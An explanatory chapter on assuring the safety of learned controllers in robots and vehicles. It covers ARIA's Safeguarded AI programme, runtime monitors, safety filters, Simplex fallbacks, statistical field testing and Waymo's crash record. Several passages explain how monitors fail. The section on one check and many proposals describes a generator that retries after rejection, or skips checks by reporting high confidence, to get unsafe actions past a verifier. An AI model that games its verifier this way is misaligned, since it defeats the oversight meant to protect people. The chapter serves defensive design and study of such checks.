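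Defenders of simulation can also make this last reply, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world. It is a strong reason to write the assumptions down, as in a world model, but it is not evidence that they are true. The criticism is therefore strongest for aims such as "cause no harm", where nobody can list the relevant effects, and much weaker for a bound such as the robot's minimum distance, which depends on a few quantities engineers can measure.

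### The programme in 2026

The largest effort to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

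Both aims have changed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay for specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for them to open-source tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme will run until the end of 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

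The change moves the work to where the critics' objection is weakest, though Ammann does not present it as a concession to them. A program is a system of symbols, so its model can be much closer to the real thing than a model of a city street or a human body. An earlier American programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

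AI is already making verification tools easier to build. Two researchers used an AI coding tool to write the verifier Vibecheck in two months, and Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the 2026 competition, with no incorrect answers in the main part. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. For the warehouse robot, the proof is only a few lines long, but engineers need measurements to justify the assumed braking deceleration of 3.92 m/s² and a monitor to detect when the brakes deliver less.

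## Runtime monitoring and enforcement

A *runtime monitor* checks a running system and can raise an alarm, block an action or hand over to a fallback. A *fallback* is a simpler, separately checked controller or action that takes over when the system can no longer rely on its main policy. A system might need both. The braking proof, for example, holds only while the brakes deliver at least 3.92 m/s², and nobody can confirm that in advance for every floor the robot will cross. A monitor can measure the deceleration while the robot is running.

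Engineers use the word "monitor" for several different mechanisms, and only some of them can support a bound.

| Mechanism | What it checks | What it does | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Whether the input resembles the training data | Raises an alarm | Nothing about the bound |
| ModelPlex monitor | Whether commands and measurements fit a proved model | Raises an alarm or starts a fallback | The proof covers the run while the check passes |
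| Action filter or shield | Whether the proposed action keeps the system recoverable | Replaces unsafe actions | A conditional bound, if the model and the set of safe states are right |
| Simplex architecture | Whether the fallback could still recover the system | Hands over control | A conditional bound, if the model is right and the fallback works |

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares a system's observations with its training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the reason to use one is that neural networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data.

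Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. One of them measures how far an observation lies from the training average, relative to the usual spread. If a robot's motor normally draws 10 amperes with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 14 is four standard deviations away and scores 4² = 16. Another detector predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and scores the error in the prediction. A cumulative-sum detector adds up small deviations over time:

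gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is a measured quantity, ν its usual value and k an allowance for noise. If worn brakes lengthen every stop by 2 cm and the allowance is 0.5 cm, the total reaches 30 cm after 20 stops, although no single stop looks unusual.

Several detectors reliably caught corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime. They were much less reliable at detecting delayed observations and changes in how the spacecraft responded to its controls. This is a serious weakness for enforcing bounds on motion. For example, oil on a floor changes how a robot responds to its brakes, but every camera image and speed reading may look ordinary until the robot tries to stop.

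A detector that works well on one kind of data may also fail on another. *SABRE* (2026) reports that several detectors that ranked near the top on natural images did worse than chance on tissue images, where they scored ordinary samples as more unusual than outliers. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), replacing only the underlying vision-language model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 settings.

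Results on robots are mixed. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested whether detectors could recognise failures of π₀.₅, the robot policy from the earlier grasping example, using an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 0.5. On a physical robot in a kitchen, the detector that measures distance from the training average scored 0.78 on familiar tasks and 0.63 on new ones. On tasks with cubes, it scored 0.68 on both familiar and new tasks. A detector could score 0.63 by catching 63% of failures and raising a false alarm in 37% of successful runs.

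Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors are flawed in principle, because they measure a network's uncertainty or the distance between its internal features rather than whether an input is unlike the training data. A network may be uncertain about a blurred picture of a familiar object, yet confident about a kind of object absent from its training data. They find that larger models and more data do not remove these errors.

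Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would not by itself show whether the system will stay within its bound. The warehouse robot can stop in time on some floors outside its trained range, and on a familiar floor it can still hit a person who steps out too close. An alarm can still be a good reason to slow the robot down or call an operator.

### Checking that a proof still applies

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for systems that already have a safety proof. The software uses the proved model to derive a formula that relates one set of measurements to the next. If the formula holds for two successive sets, the model could have produced the change between them, so the proof covers that step. The derivation is itself a formal proof, so engineers do not have to guess which quantities to check.

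Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor measures speed every 0.05 seconds. During full braking, the proved model requires the speed to fall by at least 0.196 m/s between measurements. On the oily floor it falls by only 0.074 m/s, and the monitor reports a mismatch after the first interval.

Engineers no longer need evidence that the model describes every floor the robot might meet, because the monitor checks whether the model fits the run in progress. But a passing check covers only the run so far, and the model may not fit the next patch of floor.

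The monitor also checks commands, and a bad command is easier to handle than wheel slip. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that if the monitor rejects a command before it reaches the motors, the fallback can replace it and keep the system safe. The monitor can detect wheel slip only from its physical effects. Even if it detects the slip at the earliest possible measurement, the fallback starts too late to preserve the guarantee, which required it to act when the slip began. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee that the fallback will keep the system safe only if the real system deviates from the model by at most a known amount. Without such a limit, the fallback may fail to keep the system safe.

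A monitor that checked only the limit would react even later. One of their examples is a water tank that must never overflow. The monitor allows an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, x is the current level and ε is the longest time in seconds between the controller's actions. With 2 litres of room and at most 4 seconds between actions, the maximum inflow is 0.5 litres per second. A monitor that only compared the level with the maximum would raise its alarm as the tank overflowed.

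### Filtering unsafe actions

A filter sits between the policy and the motors and replaces any command that would make the system unsafe. Many filters use a *control barrier function*. Like the barrier certificate in the braking proof, it measures a safety margin h. It must also satisfy a further condition, that in every safe state the machine has at least one available command that keeps it safe. In a common form, the filter permits a command only if

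dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as the margin does. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, warns that designers often assume, without proof, that a safe command exists within the machine's limits. In Kim's deliberately extreme example, an object with limited acceleration starts at a wall and moves into it at the speed of light. A theorem that assumes a safe controller exists would classify this object as safe. Kim therefore calls a barrier function only a candidate until someone has checked it against the machine's real limits.

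For the warehouse robot, a candidate can fail if the designers use the plain distance d as the margin and assume the robot can change speed instantly. The filter then caps the speed at γd. If γ is 10 per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s starts to slow only 0.2 m from the obstacle, and staying under the cap then takes a deceleration of 20 m/s², about five times what the designers assume the brakes can deliver. If γ is 1.9 per second, the robot starts to slow at 1.05 m and never needs more than 3.8 m/s². The margin from the braking proof, h = d − v²/(2a), works for any γ because braking at the assumed deceleration a keeps h from falling at any speed.

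Kim also points out that some published demonstrations use robots that can stop almost at once, such as arms that closely follow speed commands. A simple geometric check would keep these robots from hitting stationary objects, so the demonstrations are weak evidence for machines whose momentum keeps them from stopping quickly.

A *shield* applies the same idea to systems that designers can describe with a limited number of states. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes a shield from a formal specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. For example, a robot on a grid might use one unit of charge per move and have to avoid running out of charge away from its charger. When it has 12 units left and is 11 moves from the charger, the shield blocks a move further away, which would leave the robot 11 units for a 12-move journey. The shield does not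 depend on how the policy learned, but it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

If the barrier function is a neural network, its validity is harder to establish. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a filter trained only on synthetic warehouse data and then used on a physical delivery robot that moves at constant speed. In a representative run, the learned margin occasionally fell slightly below zero, where the guarantee no longer applies. The robot avoided collisions because the designers had also added a physical buffer around the obstacles.

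Filters can be very useful without giving a bound. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested one on robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, with no significant change in task success. Kim explains that moving obstacles are difficult for any filter because the margin can shrink even while the robot stands still, so a guarantee needs a limit on how fast the obstacles move.

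### Switching to a fallback

The *Simplex architecture* runs a complex controller alongside a simple, trusted one. A decision rule leaves the complex controller in charge but switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not bring it back to safety.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an architecture designed to let factories change their software safely. In one of the researchers' anecdotes, a plant never adopted a better process because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production. They state a theorem that a three-computer version of the architecture tolerates an unlimited number of errors in the complex controller's application software. In a demonstration, audience members could insert any bug they liked into software that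 was balancing an upright pendulum without making the control worse. Identical copies of one program would not have given this protection, as the Ariane 5 failure showed.

Developers now want to use the same arrangement for much larger networks. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. A verified controller would be available to replace the learned one.

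The fallback has to be safe in the states where it takes over. Full braking is a good fallback for a robot with a low load, but it can topple a tall one on a floor with good grip. Cutting the power may be safe for a slow robot on level ground, but not for a drone in flight.

According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), Simplex also has practical advantages over the alternatives. Near the edge of the safe region, a filter can switch on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. Designers can avoid abrupt changes by blending the two controllers' commands, but the blend may be unsafe even when both commands are safe. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers into the post.

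### A Simplex experiment on a physical robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their own version on a small wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. The monitor predicted where the main controller would take the robot over a short look-ahead period. If it predicted that the robot would leave the region from which the fallback could recover, it switched to the fallback.

In an idealised model, a look-ahead of one control step (0.05 seconds) was enough. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 simulated runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. On the physical robot, the same look-ahead failed badly. The table pools the results from nine combinations of fallback settings and path curvature.

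| Look-ahead | Interventions by the fallback | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The idealised model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot took longer to recover than the model predicted. A more detailed simulator that included wheel slip suggested that 0.5 seconds would be enough. On the real robot, 0.5 seconds still led to three violations, all in the version that could choose between two fallback settings. The sim-to-real gap therefore affected the safety mechanism itself, even though the fallback was a conventional controller and not a learned one.

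With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, the robot stayed within its limit throughout. If the 70 interventions are treated as independent trials, this result rules out violation rates above about 4% per intervention, at 95% confidence. The researchers found this look-ahead by experiment, so the original proof no longer explains why it works. They suggest adding the missing effects to the model so that the look-ahead can be derived from a future proof.

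The monitor also guarded a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. Over three runs on an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path and the fallback intervened about once per run. This shows that the monitor interfered little with the network, but three runs with a well-behaved network are little evidence of how often the monitor would fail to enforce the limit. The monitor's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds between decisions.

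### Why the policy's training can stop mattering

The braking proof does not refer to the policy. Suppose a filter allows each command only if h will still be at least zero at the end of the control step, and otherwise brakes. If the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration and the sensors are accurate, the robot stops in time whether its commands come from a carefully trained policy, a policy that exploits a simulator's errors, or a random number generator. The guarantee therefore comes from the filter, though training still determines how quickly the robot delivers its parcels and how often the filter intervenes.

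Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this separation holds. A *generator*, in their terms, is any source of proposed actions, such as a trained policy or a language model that makes plans. Before each decision, a verifier computes a set of allowed actions. The system carries out the proposal if it is in the set and otherwise starts the fallback. Their guarantee has three conditions:

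- The allowed set is sound, meaning that every action in it keeps the system within its limit and leaves the fallback able to take over.
- The generator has no way to reach the motors except through the verifier.
- The designers have shown that the fallback works, apart from a small remaining risk η.

If αₜ is an upper limit on the chance that the set at step t contains an unsafe action, they prove that

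P(violation during the run) ≤ Σ αₜ + η.

The bound holds for every generator, including one that has access to the true state of the world and selects its outputs to cause a violation. Operators can also replace the generator during a run without changing the bound.

The per-step risks have to be very small. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To keep their total below 1%, the average risk per decision must be below about three in ten million. Wan and colleagues therefore split the risk differently:

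P(violation during the run) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range the verifier estimates for it, for example if the true distance to an obstacle differs from the measured distance by more than 5 cm. εₜ is the chance that the verifier allows an action that is unsafe for some state in that range. If a fixed and correct calculation produces the set of allowed actions, every εₜ is zero and only Γ + η remains.

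The argument can again depend on the policy through Γ. Developers often calibrate a sensor's error range on recordings of one policy in operation. A new policy may take the robot into places where the sensor is less accurate, just as a new driving policy can expose errors in a simulator. Wan and colleagues therefore require the range to hold whatever the generator does.

Their theorem also assumes a correct account of which actions are safe in each state, without showing how to find them. For a physical machine, that account comes from a model. If the model overestimates how quickly the brakes can slow the machine, the filter will approve commands that end in a collision. Designers who use a filter therefore don't need to validate the policy's training for this bound, but they still have to validate the filter's model. That is usually a much smaller job, since the braking model contains only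 a distance, a speed and a deceleration.

### One check and many proposals

Many verifiers test each proposed action separately, perhaps by simulating its consequences or by asking a second network to score it, rather than computing a set of allowed actions. Wan and colleagues show that testing proposals separately can undermine the guarantee if the generator is allowed to try again after a rejection.

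Suppose that every available proposal is unsafe, and that the test wrongly approves an unsafe proposal 5% of the time. With one proposal, the chance of an unsafe action is 5%. If the generator submits ten proposals with independent test errors, and the system carries out the first one that passes, the chance becomes

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With fifty proposals it is about 92%. This can happen without a malicious generator, because planners that produce several candidates and keep the one that passes work this way. The same effect occurs in the earlier example, where developers choose the best of 20 policies by their test results.

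If a test errs on 5% of proposals, the chance of at least one error in ten proposals depends on how the errors are related. The chance stays at 5% if the errors always occur together and rises to 50% if they never do. Developers rarely know how the errors are related, so a 5% error rate per proposal does not establish a 5% error rate for the system.

Wan and colleagues prove that a guarantee against executing unsafe proposals from any generator requires controlling the chance that the set of allowed actions contains even one unsafe action. They also warn against letting the generator influence the check. For example, if the system skips the check when the generator reports high confidence, the generator can avoid the check by doing so. The system can safely narrow the allowed set to the actions that the generator suggests, because this only removes options.

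### When two states look alike

A verifier can act only on what its sensors measure. Suppose a dry floor and an oily floor produce the same camera images, but 2 m/s is safe only on the dry floor. A verifier that allows 2 m/s on 99% of dry floors will also allow it on 99% of oily floors, because it receives the same information in both cases.

Wan and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let α be the chance that the verifier allows something unsafe in the dangerous state, β the chance that it blocks the action in the safe state, and δ the total variation distance between the information it receives in the two states. Then

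α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the states look identical, δ is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100%, so no monitor can be both reliable and useful for that action. If the images differ enough that δ is 0.6, a verifier that wrongly blocks 2 m/s on 5% of dry floors will make an unsafe decision on at least 35% of oily ones. To reduce that to one in a thousand without blocking more dry floors, the developers would need a sensor with δ of at least 0.949. Taking more readings helps only if the readings differ between the two floors.

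The robot could still operate safely. The warehouse could keep oil out of the aisles, which removes the dangerous state. The verifier could allow only speeds that are safe on both floors, or start the fallback whenever it cannot tell the floors apart. But it cannot calculate which floor the robot is on when its sensors provide no information about that.

### Acting while a safe action still exists

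On the oily floor, the ModelPlex monitor described above detects the problem 0.05 seconds after the robot starts to brake from 2 m/s. By then the robot has travelled about 0.10 m and slowed to 1.93 m/s. It needs 1.26 m to stop but has only 0.50 m of clear floor left, so no braking command can prevent the collision.

The same problem can arise with any monitor for a physical system. A moving machine cannot stop and undo its last step when an error is detected, as a program often can. The monitor must therefore act while a safe action still exists, so it must check whether the system has enough margin to recover, not just whether it has reached its limit. The longer look-ahead in the wheeled-robot experiment worked because it made the monitor switch sooner.

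The warehouse robot can act in time by detecting the oil before driving onto it. Suppose a person may step out 0.6 m ahead at any moment. If the floor before the patch has a friction coefficient of 0.4, the robot must start slowing about 0.46 m from the patch's edge to be able to stop within that distance throughout its approach. If the sensor takes 0.1 seconds to produce a result, it must detect the oil another 0.2 m earlier.

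A brief brake test would not be an adequate substitute. A test that tries to slow the robot at 2 m/s² would detect oil with a friction coefficient of 0.15, because that floor allows a deceleration of only 1.47 m/s². But a floor with a coefficient of 0.3 would pass, even though the robot cannot stop in time there from 2 m/s. The test also measures only the floor under the wheels, so it would miss oil a metre ahead.

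The alternative is to choose a speed that is safe on every floor that the monitor cannot rule out.

| Lowest friction coefficient not ruled out | Highest speed that allows a stop within 0.6 m |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.33 m/s |
| 0.3 | 1.88 m/s |
| 0.4 | 2.17 m/s |

If the coefficient of friction is known only to be at least 0.15, the robot has to stay at or below about 1.3 m/s everywhere, including on dry floors. This reduces its speed by about a third. A reaction delay of 0.1 seconds lowers the limit further, to 1.19 m/s. If the warehouse installs a sensor that reliably rules out coefficients below 0.4 far enough ahead, the robot can return to 2 m/s under the same 0.6 m bound.

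## Field testing and operating records

A monitor can check only the quantities its designers chose to measure, and a proof covers only the conditions in its model. In daily use, the warehouse robot also encounters ramps, leaks and human habits that nobody listed, as often as they really occur. But serious failures are rare, so a field test can end long before the first one happens.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, such as when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate known hazardous situations explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and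 colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulated driving, and concludes that none could fully replace road testing.

### How long a rare hazard can stay hidden

Suppose that one stop in 10,000 in the warehouse falls on oil, and that the robot overshoots every time. Its chance of passing a test of 1,000 stops is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

A field test can miss a hazard that would occur daily across a fleet. A robot that overshoots on average once in 10,000 stops has a 37% chance of making 10,000 stops without overshooting, and that chance falls to 5% only after about 30,000 stops. A warehouse with 100 of these robots, each making 500 stops a shift, would have about five overshoots per shift.

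These figures assume that oil is equally likely at every stop, but real hazards often come in clusters. Suppose that a forklift leaks on one day in 100, and that one stop in 100 falls on oil that day. The overall frequency is still one in 10,000. But if the testers make 10,000 stops over ten days, the robot's chance of passing is about 90% instead of 37%, because that is the chance that the forklift leaks on none of those days. The testers would need to test on more days, since making more stops in the same ten days would hardly help.

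Once testers have identified oil on the floor as a hazard, testing it deliberately takes far fewer stops than waiting for it to occur in ordinary operation. The rate of overshoots on oil is the frequency of oil multiplied by the chance of overshooting on it. If a floor survey finds oil at one stop in 10,000, then 30 test stops on oil without an overshoot are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that such overshoots happen at most about once in 100,000 stops. Showing this through ordinary operation would take about 300,000 stops. Betschinske and colleagues describe this kind of decomposition for automatic braking systems. It works only for hazards that the testers can name, so ordinary operation remains the main way to look for others.

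### How many miles rare crashes require

The best-known calculation for vehicles is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. It starts from the American figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. It then calculates how far driverless vehicles would have to travel to support three kinds of claim at 95% confidence.

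| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the same zero-failure formula as the 3,000 braking trials. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which human drivers would cause in 8.8 billion miles. For the 11 billion miles, Kalra and Paddock also required an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it existed.

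"Driving to Safety" (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) assumed a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph. The shortest of its three tests on deaths, 275 million miles, would take that fleet 12.5 years, and the longest, 11 billion miles, would take about 500 years. The paper concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. By June 2026, Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, the shortest test would take about 16 months and the longest more than 50 years. But Waymo drives these miles with paying passengers, so the evidence comes after release.

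Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a lower figure for human-level safety because they assume a death rate about three times as high and set a weaker test. They assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, which at 30 mph is one per 30 million miles. A test of that length is too short for 95% confidence, which requires about 90 million miles. They also argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people. At that rate, one fatal accident would be expected every 30 billion miles, a distance that would take more than 140 years to drive at 4 million miles a week.

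Developers sometimes instead count disengagements, which are occasions when a human safety driver takes over from the system. These are much more common than crashes, so their rate is easier to measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a vehicle can avoid disengagements by driving on easy roads, and that near-accidents may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult cases. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that as the system improves, safety drivers may come to trust it and pay less attention, so they may take over less often when they should.

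### The stopping rule in ISO 21448

An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example of how to decide when a road test has gone on long enough. The example concerns automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. Developers first choose an acceptable rate A for this error. In the example, unnecessary braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. They then drive the distance

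τ = −ln(α)/A,

where α is the tolerated chance of passing a system whose true error rate is above A. The system passes if it makes no such error over the whole distance. This is the zero-failure formula again, so with α at 5% and an acceptable rate of one error per million kilometres, the test is about 3 million kilometres long.

The system fails if it brakes unnecessarily before the test ends. Depending on how serious the error could be, the developers must then modify the system and start a new test. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the developers may not extend the old test instead, because this would raise the chance of passing an unacceptable system. Repeating the test until the system passes would also raise that chance, just as letting a generator retry after a rejection weakens a verifier.

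Good systems also often fail under this rule. A system with half the acceptable error rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the acceptable rate passes 74% of the time. Developers can make such failures less common by deciding beforehand to allow one error. The test then has to be about 4.7 million kilometres long, but the system with a tenth of the acceptable rate passes 92% of the time.

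Developers can shorten the test because not every unnecessary braking event causes a collision. If one event in 20 does, they can accept 20 times as many events, and the required distance falls from 3 million kilometres to 150,000. However, they need evidence for the one-in-20 figure, which could be higher in dense traffic. The formula also doesn't specify where to drive. Betschinske and colleagues note that developers must justify their choice of routes, since 3 million kilometres on an empty road would meet the distance requirement but test little.

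### Adding prior evidence cautiously

The calculations so far leave out everything developers knew before the road test, which Bayesian inference can include. Assessors describe their initial beliefs with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it as results arrive. When the results contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, which assessors can rarely justify in every detail.

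*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires assessors to state only the part of their prior beliefs that they can defend. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the claim the least support. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless vehicles. In its main example, the developers aimed for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessors are 90% confident that they succeeded. The assessors need to support only the much weaker claim that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver.

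The least favourable prior places the remaining 10% of belief just above the human death rate. Of all the unacceptable vehicles, one that is barely unacceptable is the most likely to complete the test without a death. Suppose the test is 69 million miles long. A vehicle that meets the developers' goal has about a 99% chance of completing it without a death, and a vehicle just worse than a human driver has about a 47% chance. If there are no deaths, the assessors' confidence becomes

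(0.9 × 0.99)/(0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%.

Assessors who start out 90% confident that the developers met the goal need 69 million miles of driving to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. Most of that final confidence comes from the prior. Assessors who start at 10% need 476 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

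The source of the 90% therefore matters greatly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could be based on simulation, verification of a simple safety subsystem, and how similar systems performed after similar checks. This gives evidence from earlier stages a definite role, but any mistake in that evidence carries into the final figure. If a simulator leaves out ramps, assessors may start at 90% when they should have started much lower.

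Under the same assumptions, which include a smallest possible death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, their theorem implies that one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, under the least favourable prior after a death, a vehicle that meets the goal is so safe that a death would be almost impossible. The death is therefore strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet the goal.

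The method is more practical for modest limits. Suppose the warehouse needs to show that the robot overshoots at most once in 1,000 stops, and its assessors are already 90% confident that the true rate is no more than one in 10,000. About 830 successful stops would then give 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit, compared with 3,000 without the assessors' prior confidence.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

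Even a cautious method can mislead if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. The paper compares two groups of assessors, both using conservative Bayesian inference. One group's logs record the type of each failure, while the other's record only that a failure occurred.

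The missing detail made no difference as long as the monitor never failed. After one failure, the two groups of assessors needed very different amounts of new evidence to regain 95% confidence. In one case, where the failure came after about 900 billion correct decisions, assessors who knew its type needed about 10 trillion more, around a thousand times as many as assessors who did not know it. Under a weaker assumption about how rare each type of failure could be, no number of further correct decisions was enough for the assessors who knew the type.

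The type of a failure can be evidence about a monitor. Suppose a monitor missed a danger, and a sceptic believes that a good monitor almost never does this and that nearly all of its rare failures are false alarms. The sceptic would then see the missed danger as strong evidence that this monitor is a bad one. But if the log says only "failure", the entry could be a false alarm, and the sceptic no longer has strong evidence against the monitor. An assessor working from such a log can therefore choose the most pessimistic prior and still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

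Salako and Muhammad's remedy is for the assessor to repeat the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and use the lowest confidence. For a log with two failures, the combinations are two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one of each. The thousandfold difference is between two worst cases, so it does not measure how wrong an ordinary assessment would be, but it is still a good reason to record the type of each failure.

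Recording whether an intervention was necessary can be difficult, because the intervention changes what happens next. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what the vehicle would have done without the braking, often in simulation, so the answer again depends on whether the simulator is accurate.

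Salako and Muhammad also examined clustered failures, as in the example of the leaking forklift. If the assessors have any doubt that the decisions are independent, a longer run of successes at first raises their worst-case confidence but eventually lowers it, because a very long run without failures starts to look like the result of a long spell of easy conditions.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

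The largest published record of driverless operation comes from Waymo. Its figures through March 2026 covered more than 220 million miles and showed 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. A later release, through June, covered 271.3 million miles and showed a 95% reduction. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, as were crashes in which an airbag opened. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

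The next table gives approximate numbers of crashes with serious or fatal injuries, calculated from the rates that Waymo published.

| City | Driverless miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 million | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 |

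Three crashes where about 58 were expected is strong evidence of a real difference. The reduction is at least 85%, at 95% confidence. If crashes involving Waymo's vehicles were independent and their rate was constant, their rate was at most about one such crash per 35 million miles, also at 95% confidence. This probabilistic bound applies to the mix of streets, weather and software versions in the record.

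Waymo's benchmark covers all human drivers in the same areas, including people who are drunk or distracted and people in old cars. It therefore compares Waymo's vehicles with present traffic rather than with a careful driver in a modern car. Waymo acknowledges this and says that nobody has reliable figures for how far sober, attentive drivers travel. Insurance data provide a partial check, because they allow a comparison with newer cars. In a study of 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

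Other choices in the comparison matter somewhat more. Waymo adjusts the human rate for injury crashes upward because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for where in a city its vehicles drive, but not for the time of day. The count of serious injuries may miss some crashes because Waymo classifies them from police reports, which it cannot always obtain.

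Quartz, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports further criticisms. The vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, there have been too few severe crashes for precise comparisons, and much of the research comes from Waymo or its partners. Critics have asked for more independent evaluation. However, Waymo must report its crashes to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data behind its calculations so other researchers can repeat them. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute, whom Waymo quotes in its June announcement, thinks the consistency between cities supports the conclusions.

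### Deaths, new cities and other roads

Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the 275 million figure applies only if no deaths occur and the system stays the same throughout the test. At the average American rate for 2013, human driving would have resulted in about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

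A service new to a city has little local safety data. Waymo's vehicles had no serious crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human rate, but human drivers covering the same distance would have had about a 15% chance of also having none. Less severe crashes give a clearer result sooner. Waymo's vehicles had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta, compared with 6.44 for human drivers.

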